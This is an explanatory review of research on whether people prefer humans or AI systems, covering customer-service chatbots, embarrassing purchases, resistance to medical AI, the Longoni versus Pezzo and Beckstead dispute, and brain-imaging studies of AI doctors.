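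Suppose the phone company tells the customer with the duplicate charge that she will wait 10 minutes for a human agent, who will need 5 minutes to refund her. (These times are invented.) A chatbot can start immediately. It takes 3 minutes and succeeds 40% of the time, close to the rate in the survey. If it fails, she joins the same 10-minute queue and then spends 5 minutes with the agent. Her expected time with the chatbot is:

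3 + 0.6 × (10 + 5) = 12 minutes

That is less than the 15 minutes she would spend by going straight to the human. The chatbot saves time on average whenever its success rate exceeds its own time divided by the human channel's total time. Here that threshold is 3 / 15, or 20%, which even a fairly bad chatbot can exceed.

But 12 minutes is an average. The customer will spend 3 minutes if the chatbot succeeds and 18 if it doesn't, and 18 is more likely. If she goes straight to the human, she knows she will be done in 15. Even someone with no feelings about machines could sensibly choose the human to avoid the uncertainty.

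In an experiment by Kagan and colleagues, participants made 33 choices between a "live agent" channel with a wait and a chatbot channel that might fail and send them on to an agent. Before getting paid, they had to sit through three of their choices in real time. In the short version, each stage lasted about 20 seconds, so the live agent took 40 seconds, and the chatbot took 20 if it worked and 60 if it didn't. On average, the two channels took equally long when the chatbot's success rate was 50%, and the chatbot was 10 seconds faster when it was 75%.

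To find out how much of the reluctance was about machines, the researchers also removed the labels. One group chose between two unnamed channels that looked identical, and another chose between unnamed channels whose times were certain. People who cared only about average time would have picked the two-stage channel in 5.5 of every 11 choices. Even with no labels and no uncertainty, participants picked it only 4.47 times in the short version and 4.32 times in the version with doubled waits, apparently because they disliked the transfer itself. Uncertainty made the two-stage channel even less popular.

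The researchers call this reluctance gatekeeper aversion, and it would apply equally to a human receptionist who can settle only some requests. When the chatbot channel was faster on average, the share of people choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if they had chosen only to save time. Telling people that the gatekeeper was a chatbot lowered the share by at most another 10 points, and that difference was statistically clear only with the longer waits.

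In two preliminary tests where the human and the chatbot performed identically, about half of participants chose the human (56 of 113 and 49 of 100). In the Metrigy poll, by contrast, a large majority still wanted the human when the outcome was the same. The experiment has the advantage that participants' choices had real consequences. But its "live agent" was only a set of pictures and prompts, and participants had no problem that a sympathetic person could help with. When research assistants later staffed the live chat, fewer people chose the chatbot. People probably do prefer a human to an equally good chatbot, but less strongly than the polls suggest.

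Companies can reduce gatekeeper aversion without improving the chatbot. In the version with longer waits, showing people the average time for each channel raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 points. With short waits, this made little difference, but a chatbot that admitted when it couldn't handle a request drew 5 to 10 points more than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. The effect of admitting limits is relevant to language models, which can produce a plausible answer to almost anything.

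A company can also reward customers for trying the chatbot by moving them up the queue if it fails. If the phone company did this and customers then waited 2 minutes for an agent, their expected time would fall to 3 + 0.6 × (2 + 5) = 7.2 minutes. Even if the chatbot failed, they would spend 10 minutes, less than if they had gone straight to the human. Kagan and colleagues estimate that measures like these could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy service.

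The waits in this experiment were a minute or two at most, and participants were online workers with a fixed payment. Doubling the waits made people avoid the chatbot more, so *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the study, warns that higher stakes reduce chatbot use. But no participant stood to lose money, and a disputed bill might change behaviour more than an extra forty seconds does. Participants who had used chatbots in daily life chose the chatbot channel 13–26% more often than those who hadn't. This fits the sales calls, where experience with AI also helped, but people who like chatbots are more likely to have used them in the first place.

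### Angry customers

Customers often reach a chatbot after something has gone wrong. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) studied how anger changes customers' reactions to a chatbot, and in particular whether giving it a name and a face helps.

The researchers started with 461,689 chatbot sessions from a mobile phone company in one European country, recorded in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a profile page with her likes and dislikes. Customers who left a rating gave an average of 2.16 stars out of 5. The researchers counted how often customers used the chatbot's name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person, and used software to measure the share of angry words in their messages. Among customers who showed anger, those who used the name more were less satisfied. Among the rest, using the name made no difference to satisfaction.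 However, only 7.5% of sessions had a rating and the study was not randomised, so the researchers then ran experiments.

In the first experiment, 201 people read about a camera that had arrived broken before a trip. Half read an infuriating version with delays, time on hold and transfers between representatives. Everyone then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a portrait and wrote in the first person. Both chatbots gave the same help. The angry group gave Jamie 2.09 stars and the plain system 2.58, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. The calm group gave Jamie 3.44 and the plain system 3.16, but chance could explain that difference.

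Crolic and colleagues' explanation is that a human-like chatbot raises expectations it can't meet. In a later experiment, people expected more of Jamie than of the plain system before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7) and judged the two about equally afterwards. Angry participants were less willing to buy from the company if they had chatted with Jamie (an average of 2.73, against 3.57 for the plain system). Calm participants were just as disappointed with Jamie but no less willing to buy.

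Two results support this account. When the chatbot answered the question fully, angry people rated the company the same whichever chatbot they had used. And when the introduction warned them that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up, they no longer expected more of Jamie than of the other chatbot. Anger seems to matter more than unhappiness in general, because people who read a sad version of the story preferred Jamie.

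Several of the differences are only just statistically significant, and one test of the full explanation was not significant. The participants were also imagining that they were angry. Still, the pattern appears in both the phone company's data and the experiments.

The Chinese truck drivers responded better to a chatbot that talked like a person, but they had no grievance, and the chatbot could do everything its call required. Human touches seem to help when a chatbot can do what the customer needs and to hurt when an annoyed customer finds out that it can't. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, likewise argue from a field experiment on persuasion calls that companies should fit a chatbot's voice to the social situation instead of looking for one voice that works everywhere.

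The *Blame the Bot* studies show that an angry customer is better off with a plain chatbot than a human-like one, at least if the chatbot may fail. None of the studies included a human agent, so they didn't test whether she would be better off still with a person, though that is plausible and the polls support it.

### Embarrassing purchases

*Avoiding embarrassment online* (Jin, Walker and Reczek, 2024) found that people who are worried about how they come across feel less embarrassed with a chatbot than with a human agent. According to Mendoza College of Business, where Jin teaches, people shopping for diarrhoea medicine or acne cream would rather deal with a chatbot, even when they are alone at home.

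Tech Channel News' *Why consumers sometimes prefer chatbots for sensitive purchases?* reports an experiment in which more than 80% of participants preferred a chatbot pharmacist for diarrhoea medicine. They had no such preference for hay fever medicine. Both are ordinary remedies that a pharmacist could advise on, so the difference suggests that embarrassment, rather than general trust in chatbots for medicines, produced the result.

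The explanation is that people think a chatbot has less of a mind. In a conference poster, Jin (2021) describes how shoppers feel less embarrassed in front of a chatbot because they believe it is less able to feel emotions. On the sales calls, customers bought less from a disclosed chatbot partly because it seemed to lack empathy. That same lack is an advantage for someone buying haemorrhoid cream, who doesn't expect the chatbot to mock them.

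Disclosure has the opposite effect when shoppers are embarrassed. If they can't tell whether they are chatting with a person or a machine, they worry that someone may be judging them, and a chatbot with human manners makes that worse. A company that sells personal lubricant would therefore do well to state clearly that its assistant is a chatbot and to make it sound like one, whereas the company that sold financial products by phone had an incentive to do the opposite.

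It is unclear how far this extends. Jin says the products tested were everyday items that people could easily be embarrassed to buy, including anti-wrinkle cream and adult toys. She expects similar results for women getting a quote for car repairs and men shopping for cosmetics, because both may feel judged, but says this needs testing. In customer service, someone who has missed three payments might find it easier to ask a chatbot for more time than to explain herself to a stranger, although she might also want the stranger's sympathy.

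### Who has the advantage, and how good the evidence is

| Situation | Advantage | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested sales call with disclosure at the start | Proficient human | Strong for this company: real purchases, random assignment and a very large effect. Luo and colleagues tested scripted calls only |
| Sales call without disclosure | Neither, if the human is proficient; the chatbot, if not | The same experiment |
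| Call with an offer of paid work | Unknown; disclosure costs some responses but little interest | Strong on disclosure, with 11,000 drivers, but Xu and colleagues had no human callers |
| Chatbot that may fail and hand the customer over | Human | Good: Kagan and colleagues' participants lived with their choices, but waits were short |
| Equal speed and success | Neither in the experiment, human in polls | Weak: two small tests with a simulated agent |
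| Angry customer with an unsolved problem | Probably human | Indirect: Crolic and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot |
| Embarrassing purchase | Chatbot that is clearly a machine | Moderate: several experiments from one team, on a narrow set of products |

Better technology should affect the preferences in this table differently. Suppose a language model raised the phone company's success rate from 40% to 80%. The customer's expected time would fall from 12 minutes to 6 (3 + 0.2 × 15), and she would finish in 3 minutes four times out of five. She would have much less reason to avoid the chatbot's queue, although she might need several good experiences before she believed the chatbot had improved. An angry customer would also have less to be angry about, since a name and a face did not count against a chatbot that solved the problem.

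The sales calls are different because the chatbot was as good as the proficient salespeople, and customers still turned away once they knew it was a chatbot. A more skilled chatbot might not bring them back. An experiment would show which of these two patterns is more typical of customer service if it randomly assigned customers with real complaints to a human agent or a language model and told them which they had. The trials at Taobao and in Zhang and Narayandas's study come closest, but in both a human agent was still in charge of the chat.

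## The 2019 experiments on resistance to medical AI

The sales calls did not show whether customers disliked dealing with a machine or doubted its ability. Medicine allows a cleaner test because researchers can describe a human and an AI system as equally accurate and see whether people still prefer the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) did this in most of the nine studies in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that people are reluctant to use medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them.

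According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, the researchers defined medical AI as any machine that applies an algorithm or a statistical model to tasks such as perceiving, reasoning or conversing in patient care. That would include both a program that reads photographs of moles and a chatbot. But the AI providers in the experiments were hypothetical and described in a few lines, even where participants' choices were real.

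### Uptake and price

Study 1 offered participants a health assessment. Some read that a human would provide it and others that an AI would, with the same accuracy rate. Those offered the AI were less likely to accept. Each participant saw only one provider, so the difference didn't come from comparing the two side by side.

In Study 2, participants would pay more to switch from an AI provider to an equally accurate human than to switch the other way. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* reports a similar preference in a Dutch survey about skin checks. People would pay more for an AI app if a dermatologist took part remotely, and they would pay the most, a median of €50, to see a dermatologist in person.

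### When the AI is more accurate

In Studies 3A to 3C, participants compared two providers directly. The service was skin cancer screening in 3A, sorting possible emergencies by urgency in 3B and implanting a pacemaker in 3C. Provider X was always a human, while Provider Y was a second human for some participants and a computer for others. Y's record was equal to, slightly better than or much better than X's. Participants rated their preference from 1 (X) to 7 (Y), with 4 meaning no preference.

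When the human and the computer had equal performance records, participants leaned towards the human or were close to indifferent. They rated a superior computer lower than an equally superior human. Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resist medical AI even when they know it performs better.

In their 2020 commentary, Pezzo and Beckstead drew the opposite conclusion from the same ratings. The table shows the averages for participants who chose between a human and a better computer. The figures in brackets are the lower ends of the confidence intervals that Pezzo and Beckstead calculated, assuming groups of equal size.

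| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening (3A) | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Sorting emergencies (3B) | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker surgery (3C) | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

All six averages are above 4, so participants on average preferred the more accurate computer to the human. The preference was weak when the computer was only slightly better at skin cancer screening. The average there was 4.64, so many participants may still have wanted the doctor.

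The two readings differ because they are based on different comparisons. Longoni and colleagues compared two groups of participants and found that a better computer attracted people less than a better human did. Pezzo and Beckstead looked at what the people who were offered a computer preferred. A patient with a suspicious mole is in the second situation, since she has to choose between the providers available to her.

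Accuracy also mattered more than the type of provider. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.45 to 0.48 for accuracy and 0.13 to 0.22 for whether provider Y was a human or a computer.

The 2019 paper describes participants as less sensitive to an AI provider's performance. If that fully explained the ratings, the gap between the human and the computer should have widened as Y's lead in accuracy grew. The researchers found no significant interaction, so there was no clear sign that the gap changed with accuracy. The ratings look more like a fixed penalty for being a machine, which a large enough lead can outweigh.

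### The dispute over what the paper claimed

Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They distinguished non-compensatory decisions, in which a patient refuses every AI provider, however accurate or cheap, from compensatory ones, in which a patient dislikes AI but accepts it for a better result or a lower price. They said that their participants were making compensatory decisions, and pointed out that study 2 had measured the price at which people were indifferent between a human and an AI provider. They called the non-compensatory interpretation "inaccurate and obviously wrong".

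Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, answered that it had not been obvious to readers that accuracy could overcome resistance to medical AI. Of the more than 25 articles they knew of that cited the 2019 paper, none mentioned this, and two cited the paper as evidence that people avoid AI even when it is more accurate. It isn't obvious in theory either, because a patient can accept that an AI system is right 90% of the time and still believe that her own case is one of the exceptions.

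Pezzo and Beckstead overstated their case when they wrote that resistance occurs only when the AI and the human are equally accurate. In studies 3A to 3C, even a computer with the better record was less popular than a human with an equally good one. They did establish that a better record was enough, on average, to make people choose the computer. Longoni and colleagues established that people find a provider less appealing if it is a machine. Whether this matters in a clinic depends on how much extra accuracy it takes to offset it.

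### How much accuracy is a human worth?

In Study 4, a conjoint study, participants made several choices among three providers that differed in type ("Human" or "Robotic"), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). The average utilities were −29.78 for a robotic provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Longoni and colleagues concluded that provider type mattered most, with accuracy a close second and cost a distant third.

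That ranking treats the three numbers as if they were in the same unit, and the published table gives no units. The 26.54 could be the value of going from 81% to 87%, of going up one three-point level, or of a single percentage point. The same uncertainty applies to cost. Dividing 29.78 by the other two figures gives very different results under each reading:

| If the figures for accuracy and cost describe | Accuracy lead the AI needs to match a human | Extra price people would pay for a human |
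|---|---|---|
| The whole range (6 points, $40) | 6.7 points | $532 |
| One level (3 points, $20) | 3.4 points | $266 |
| One unit (1 point, $1) | 1.1 points | $13 |

On the first reading, people would still narrowly prefer a human with 81% accuracy to an AI with 87%, so no lead in the study was big enough to make them choose the AI. But that reading also implies that people would pay over $500 extra to have a human perform a service that cost between $20 and $60. The last reading is probably right, because it gives a believable price and agrees better with studies 3A to 3C, in which a slight lead was enough.

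If so, the ranking of the three features is wrong. Going from the worst to the best level would be worth about 159 for accuracy (6 × 26.54) and 90 for cost (40 × 2.24), but only 30 for the type of provider. The average participant would still prefer a human when everything else was equal, but would prefer an AI if it was two points more accurate.

Pezzo and Beckstead had a different objection to study 4. Each participant responded to only 7 of the 18 possible combinations of type, accuracy and cost, so nobody could directly compare the ratings of a more accurate AI and a less accurate human. They sketched two imaginary sets of results in which people liked both humans and accuracy. The best AI ranked below the worst human in one set and above the worst human in the other. Finding that both features matter doesn't distinguish these cases. The utilities could, but only if their units were clear.

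In the same table, the standard deviation for the robotic provider was 52.23, much larger than the average of −29.78. If this describes the spread between participants, and their utilities follow a bell curve, more than a quarter would have preferred the robotic provider at the same accuracy and price. The standard deviation for accuracy was only 10.94, so nearly everyone wanted higher accuracy.

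### Uniqueness neglect

In Studies 5 and 6, Longoni and colleagues looked for the reason behind the resistance. They proposed uniqueness neglect, people's worry that an AI system will overlook what is particular about their case. People tend to see their own health and circumstances as unusual, and they expect a machine to treat every patient the same way. A patient who thinks like this has a reason to discount an AI system's accuracy rate, because it describes how well the system does with other people.

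Study 5 found that people who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant to medical AI. Study 6 measured people's worry that the AI would overlook their individual circumstances, as well as their preference for a human, and a mediation analysis found that the worry statistically accounted for the preference. This method can't rule out that the influence runs the other way, since someone who dislikes the AI for another reason, such as its coldness, may also agree that it would ignore her circumstances.

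The last three studies tried to remove the worry, and in each of them the resistance disappeared.

In study 7, the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. That fits their explanation, although the word may also have made the service sound better in general.

In study 8, participants considered care for someone else instead of themselves. This is the more convincing test because only the patient changed, and a general dislike of machines should have applied to the other patient too. However, people may also be less particular about care they won't receive.

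In Study 9, the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing the doctor, and the resistance disappeared. This is the most useful result for hospitals, which mostly have doctors to put in charge, but it is the weakest evidence about uniqueness neglect. A doctor can notice what is unusual about a patient, but can also reassure her, explain the decision and take the blame if it is wrong, and any of these could have removed the resistance.

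### One in ten during the pandemic

In their reply to Pezzo and Beckstead, Longoni and colleagues suggested that people might prefer an algorithm when they have a stigmatised condition, such as a sexually transmitted disease, or when meeting them could endanger the provider's life, as in COVID-19 triage. The first case is much like embarrassing purchases, for which shoppers prefer a chatbot.

In *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, Frank, Elbæk and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Denmark and France in April and May 2020, using samples that matched each population in age and sex. Participants chose between a human physician and a medical AI to diagnose them for COVID-19, and 9.5% of Danish participants and 9.2% of French participants chose the AI. The abstract gives 1,068 participants, but the choices it summarises add up to 1,163.

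The apparently much stronger resistance than in 2019 may reflect the question, which gave no accuracy rate for either provider. Pezzo and Beckstead cite the psychologist Hal Arkes's suggestion that people who aren't told how accurate a computer is probably assume it is worse than a human. A nine-to-one majority for the physician is therefore compatible with studies 3A to 3C, in which people knew the computer was better.

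The survey also measured uniqueness neglect, the worry that a provider would miss what was unique about the respondent's condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, Danes rated this worry at 0.52 for the AI and 0.47 for the physician, and the French rated it at 0.70 and 0.69. Trust differed much more between the two providers. Danes rated their trust at 0.56 for the AI and 0.76 for the physician, and the French rated theirs at 0.63 and 0.85.

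Frank and colleagues then tested which attitudes predicted the choice and reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on an attitude have twice the odds of choosing the AI. The ratio for trust in the AI was about 7.4. The ratio for the worry that the AI would neglect one's uniqueness was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.03, so this worry may have made no difference. The ratio for the same worry about the physician was 1.44, which was statistically significant.

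People who felt overlooked by doctors were more open to the AI, as were people with a weaker sense of belonging. ConsultantLive reports a similar result from a study led by Susanne Gaube of University College London, in which people who generally mistrusted medical professionals were more likely to choose a smartphone app over a dermatologist for skin cancer screening.

The survey doesn't refute the 2019 explanation. The estimate for neglect by the AI pointed in the expected direction and narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis also adjusted for trust in the AI, which would hide much of the effect if people distrust an AI because they expect it to overlook them. But respondents worried almost equally about neglect by physicians, which counts somewhat against the theory that people see this as a fault of machines in particular.

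### Does a supervising doctor remove the resistance?

Later experiments have given mixed support to Study 9. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,276 adults to rate a doctor. Some were told that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and the rest read nothing about AI. People rated the doctor lower for competence, trustworthiness and empathy whenever AI was mentioned. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 with administrative AI and 3.16 with diagnostic AI.

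Uniqueness neglect can't easily explain the drop for administrative AI, since a program that handles paperwork doesn't assess anyone's symptoms. Perhaps people saw the doctor as less capable or less committed. But the differences were fairly small, and the ratings for the three uses of AI did not differ significantly.

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023) tested the effect of a supervising doctor more directly. In half of its scenarios, the patient's own doctor promised to explain the AI's advice and take it into account in the treatment decision. The researchers expected this to make people more willing to choose the AI, but it did not. People were more willing when the AI was proven more accurate or when the doctor nudged them toward it, but resistance persisted.

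A doctor's presence does seem to help in other studies. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now* reports that researchers in Michigan found US adults more likely to trust and choose medical AI in scenarios with a clinician present. Better performance, Food and Drug Administration approval and representative data also helped. Representative data may ease a version of the 2019 worry, since a patient can ask whether the system has learned from people like her.

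The amount of work left to the doctor may explain some of the disagreement. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026) describes a national survey experiment in China that varied how much AI did in family doctor care. People's intention to seek care was fairly stable at low levels of AI involvement and fell sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. The fall was smaller when the AI was a specialised medical model.

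Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, looked more closely at the roles of the doctor and the AI. They asked 489 people in Germany, and then another 570, to imagine being a patient at four eye consultations. Depending on the version, the doctor worked without AI, used an AI system that marked features in images of the retina, or used one that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The second experiment varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output straight away or only after forming an independent opinion.

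Participants rated their trust in the decisions from 1 to 7. They also rated how far they agreed with statements such as that the provider would ignore their unique circumstances, so a higher score means more uniqueness neglect. These are the results of the second experiment:

| How the doctor worked | Uniqueness neglect | Trust in the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.93 | 5.17 |
| AI marked the images, doctor looked straight away | 2.79 | 5.51 |
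| AI marked the images, doctor judged first | 2.89 | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor looked straight away | 3.46 | 4.87 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor judged first | 3.07 | 5.35 |

The worry rose clearly only when the AI suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had formed one. Participants trusted decisions more when the AI only marked the images than when the doctor used no AI. Many wrote that they feared the doctor would rely too much on the machine, a worry about the doctor's judgment as well as the AI's.

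Even in the worst case, average uniqueness neglect stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4, and people were not significantly less willing to follow the advice than when the doctor worked alone. The participants were about 25 years old on average, and roughly 70% were women. The researchers excluded people who misremembered how the doctor had used AI. In the first experiment, the effect on uniqueness neglect was no longer significant with these people included, so patients who don't notice such details may not mind them.

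### Is uniqueness neglect still the explanation?

Patients still raise the concern without a researcher suggesting it. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), an interview study, reports that roughly three quarters of 36 patients worried that AI could not provide empathy and care suited to the individual. Most patients and the people supporting them wanted the treating physician to have the final say. These patients had a serious condition and a long medical history, so they had good reason to think their case differed from the average. Their answers also combined empathy with individual care, whereas the 2019 experiments tried to separate the concern about individual care from other motives.

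Newer theories still include personalisation, but no longer as the only factor. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 review of many experiments and its proposal that people favour AI only if it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation. The first condition allows for Pezzo and Beckstead's point about accuracy. The second is close to uniqueness neglect, but it depends on the task as well as on how unusual the patient feels.

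Another explanation comes from Cadario (2020), whose team included two of the 2019 authors. The team found that people overestimate how well they understand medical decisions, and do so more when a doctor makes the decision than when an algorithm does. They feel they know how a doctor examines a mole, though few could describe it. If this explains some of the resistance, a company could reduce it by explaining its software. The team tested this with Google ads for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times. More people clicked on the ad when it briefly explained how the algorithm worked. Like the test with ads for dating advice, this one recorded only clicks.

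The content of the diagnosis matters too. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation than a human's when the result was good news. Anxiety about health strengthened the effect. The 2019 theory doesn't by itself predict this, since an AI that overlooks what is particular about a patient could be wrong in either direction. But a patient who is wrongly told that her mole is dangerous will probably see a doctor who can correct the mistake, whereas one who is wrongly told that it is harmless may not see anyone.

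## Brain-imaging studies of patients and AI doctors

In the experiments on medical AI, people said what they would choose, but they may not know, or may not admit, how they feel about a machine asking about their health. Some marketing researchers have therefore used brain scans to look for those feelings. Their two main papers on medical consultations both conclude that AI cannot yet replace doctors.

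### What a scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly and with a delay, by tracking blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, the blood vessels there deliver more oxygen than the cells use, and within a few seconds this changes the magnetic signal that the scanner records. Each measurement covers a block of tissue that is usually a few millimetres wide and contains a very large number of neurons.

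The whole brain is active all the time, so one reading means little by itself. Researchers therefore subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another, and call the difference a contrast. In an invented example, a region's signal rises 0.9% above its resting level when a woman hears advice from a doctor and 0.6% when she hears it from an AI, so the contrast is 0.3 percentage points. Researchers calculate this for tens of thousands of points in the brain, then test where the difference is consistent enough across participants that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

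The brain regions a study identifies depend on which conditions the researchers compare. Chen, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Objective Risk in Trust Decisions Under Varying Social Distance*, scanned people during a trust game, in which a player decides whether to hand money to someone who may not return any. Compared with a baseline, the game engaged prefrontal and parietal regions, at the front and upper back of the brain. Decisions to trust produced more activity than decisions to distrust in prefrontal and visual regions.

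### The same conversation from a doctor and an AI

Yun, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Behavioral and neural evidence on consumer responses to human doctors*, combined a behavioural study with an fMRI study. In the behavioural study, people said they would use a medical AI's services if it talked to them in a personalised rather than mechanical way. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship*, a review, adds that a personalised conversation made people more willing to follow the AI's recommendations, but that they were still more likely to prefer a doctor's. In the 2019 experiments on uniqueness neglect, by contrast, resistance to medical AI disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised.

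The scanner study compared identical personalised conversations with a doctor and with an AI. Activity rose in brain areas that the researchers associate with prosociality, the inclination to help and cooperate with others, when people talked with the doctor, and in areas they link to apathy when people talked with the AI. They conclude that some people's implicit attitudes differ from the intentions they express, and that replacing doctors with medical AI is still unrealistic.

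Even if the scans did detect apathy, that would not contradict what people said, since someone can feel nothing for a cash machine and still use it every week. Fear or disgust would be a better reason than apathy to expect people to stay away.

The review suggests that patients may accept AI more readily as an assistant to doctors than as a replacement. That is plausible, but the two studies it describes compared an AI with a doctor and did not test an AI assisting a doctor.

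*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* also reports that personalisation affected choices. Overall, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. A promise that the clinic would listen to the patient, including in a 45-minute interview, raised the odds of choosing it by 27%, which would move someone with a 50% chance of choosing the AI to about 56%. The clinic's staff did the listening, so the personal attention came partly from people. Proof that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds by 48%, which would move the same person from 50% to about 60%.

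### The 2024 follow-up

*Psychology & Marketing*, which published the 2021 paper, also published a follow-up. *Consumers' responses to personalized service from medical artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2024) again combined behavioural data and brain scans. In its first study, people reported greater well-being after a highly personalised consultation, whether with a doctor or an AI. But even after a highly personalised consultation with the AI, they preferred a human doctor for the next visit. Perceived empathy statistically accounted for this preference.

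The second study used fMRI and found that the anterior cingulate cortex, deep in the front of the brain, was more active in highly personalised consultations, whether the doctor was human or AI. The temporal occipital fusiform cortex, on the underside of the brain, was more active in consultations with a human doctor, regardless of how personalised they were. Activity in both regions correlated with people's willingness to return to the provider they had just seen.

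These results fit less well with the 2021 paper than the similar conclusions suggest. The earlier claim was that personalisation has a different effect when it comes from an AI. To test that, researchers have to compare two differences:

(personalised doctor − mechanical doctor) − (personalised AI − mechanical AI)

Suppose personalisation raises a region's signal by 0.3 points with the doctor and doesn't change it with the AI. The difference between the two effects is then 0.3, and the provider affects how people respond to personalisation. If personalisation raises the signal by 0.3 points with both, the difference is zero. The 2024 paper's findings on the anterior cingulate cortex and on well-being are closer to the second case. Finding a region active with one provider and inactive with the other doesn't establish such a difference, because one response may fall just above the threshold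 for statistical significance and the other just below it.

The two papers highlight different brain areas, so both could be right. But the later one suggests that patients respond to personalisation from both an AI and a doctor, and separately favour the human. That resembles the 2019 ratings, in which machines seemed to score lower than humans by roughly the same amount whether the provider was more or less accurate.

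### From a brain region to a feeling

Neither study observed apathy or empathy in the scanner. Neuroscientists call it reverse inference when researchers infer a feeling from activity in a brain region. Earlier work shows that the region tends to be active when people have the feeling, so the researchers conclude that people must have the feeling when the region is active. This works only if few other things activate the region.

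Suppose a region is active in 80% of people who feel apathetic and in 40% of people who don't, and that before the scan there was a 30% chance that a participant felt apathetic. (These figures are also invented.) If the region is active, the chance that she feels apathetic is:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.46

The scan has raised the chance that she is apathetic from 30% to 46%, so she is still more likely not to be. If only 5% of people who are not apathetic showed the same activity, the chance would be 87%.

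The two regions in the 2024 paper are far from that second case. The anterior cingulate cortex responds to pain, mistakes, conflicting information and mental effort, among other things. A highly personalised consultation may engage it because people feel cared for, or because they have more details about themselves to take in. The fusiform cortex helps people recognise faces, bodies, objects and written words. If participants saw a doctor's face in one condition and a robot or an icon in the other, the difference in fusiform activity might come mostly from what they saw. The correlation between that activity and willingness to return would then be harder to explain, though people who look longer at a doctor may also like her more.

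Studies outside medicine suggest that trust is also hard to locate in a single brain region. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, participants reported changes in their trust while working with a simulated robot. Measures of how brain regions interacted predicted these changes better than measures of activity within regions.

### Staged consultations and small samples

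Participants in brain-imaging studies lie still in a narrow, noisy scanner, and the consultation they take part in has no bearing on their treatment. A scan may be harder to fake than a questionnaire answer about what someone intends to do, but both measure reactions to a scenario.

Some researchers have tried to make the exchange more natural. In *Precuneus brain response changes differently during human–robot and human–human dyadic social interaction*, 24 people in a scanner talked live with a person and with a robotic head that had a projected face. The participants believed they were discussing images from advertising campaigns for a marketing study, but the person was actually a member of the research team. An analysis of the same recordings, *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity*, found that activity in two brain regions tracked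 how happy the human's face seemed, but not how happy the robot's did. This supports the idea that people respond differently to a human partner than to a machine, although a projected face may also be harder to read than a real one.

Other researchers have scanned people with an actual medical complaint. Neuroscience News describes a pilot trial of Lumen, a voice-based coach that guides people through problem-solving treatment. Ajilore and colleagues randomly assigned 63 adults with mild-to-moderate depression or anxiety, 42 to Lumen and 21 to a waiting list, then followed their symptoms and brain activity for 16 weeks. The trial tested whether the coach helped and included no human therapist, so it can't show whether patients would have responded differently to a person.

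Scanning is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Chen and colleagues, who call their study exploratory, could use scans from only 20 of their 23 participants because the other three moved their heads too much. If a study of 20 people found a correlation of 0.5 between activity in some brain region and willingness to return to an AI doctor, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, or from almost no relationship to a strong one.

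Small studies also tend to exaggerate the relationships they find. With 20 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, the study will either miss it or report a figure more than twice as high. *Updated Reviews and Trends in Consumer Neuroscience* calls for better guidelines on the validity of brain imaging in this field and for combining it with other methods.

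### Can AI replace doctors?

The 2024 paper states that "medical AI cannot currently replace human doctors". Its evidence is that people preferred a doctor for the next visit and that a region of the brain was more active when they consulted one. But this doesn't show what people would choose if the AI were more accurate, or if the doctor had no appointments for three weeks. In the 2019 experiments, people on average preferred the machine when it had a better record. Whether AI could replace doctors also depends on whether it treats patients as well as doctors do, which brain scans of patients can't measure.

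The scans suggest that personalisation and the presence of a human affect patients separately, so a more attentive AI would make patients feel better without removing their preference for a doctor. The paper's own behavioural study had already found this more directly, by asking people how they felt and whom they wanted to see next. The imaging is most useful for generating hypotheses about why this happens, which researchers would then have to test outside the scanner.

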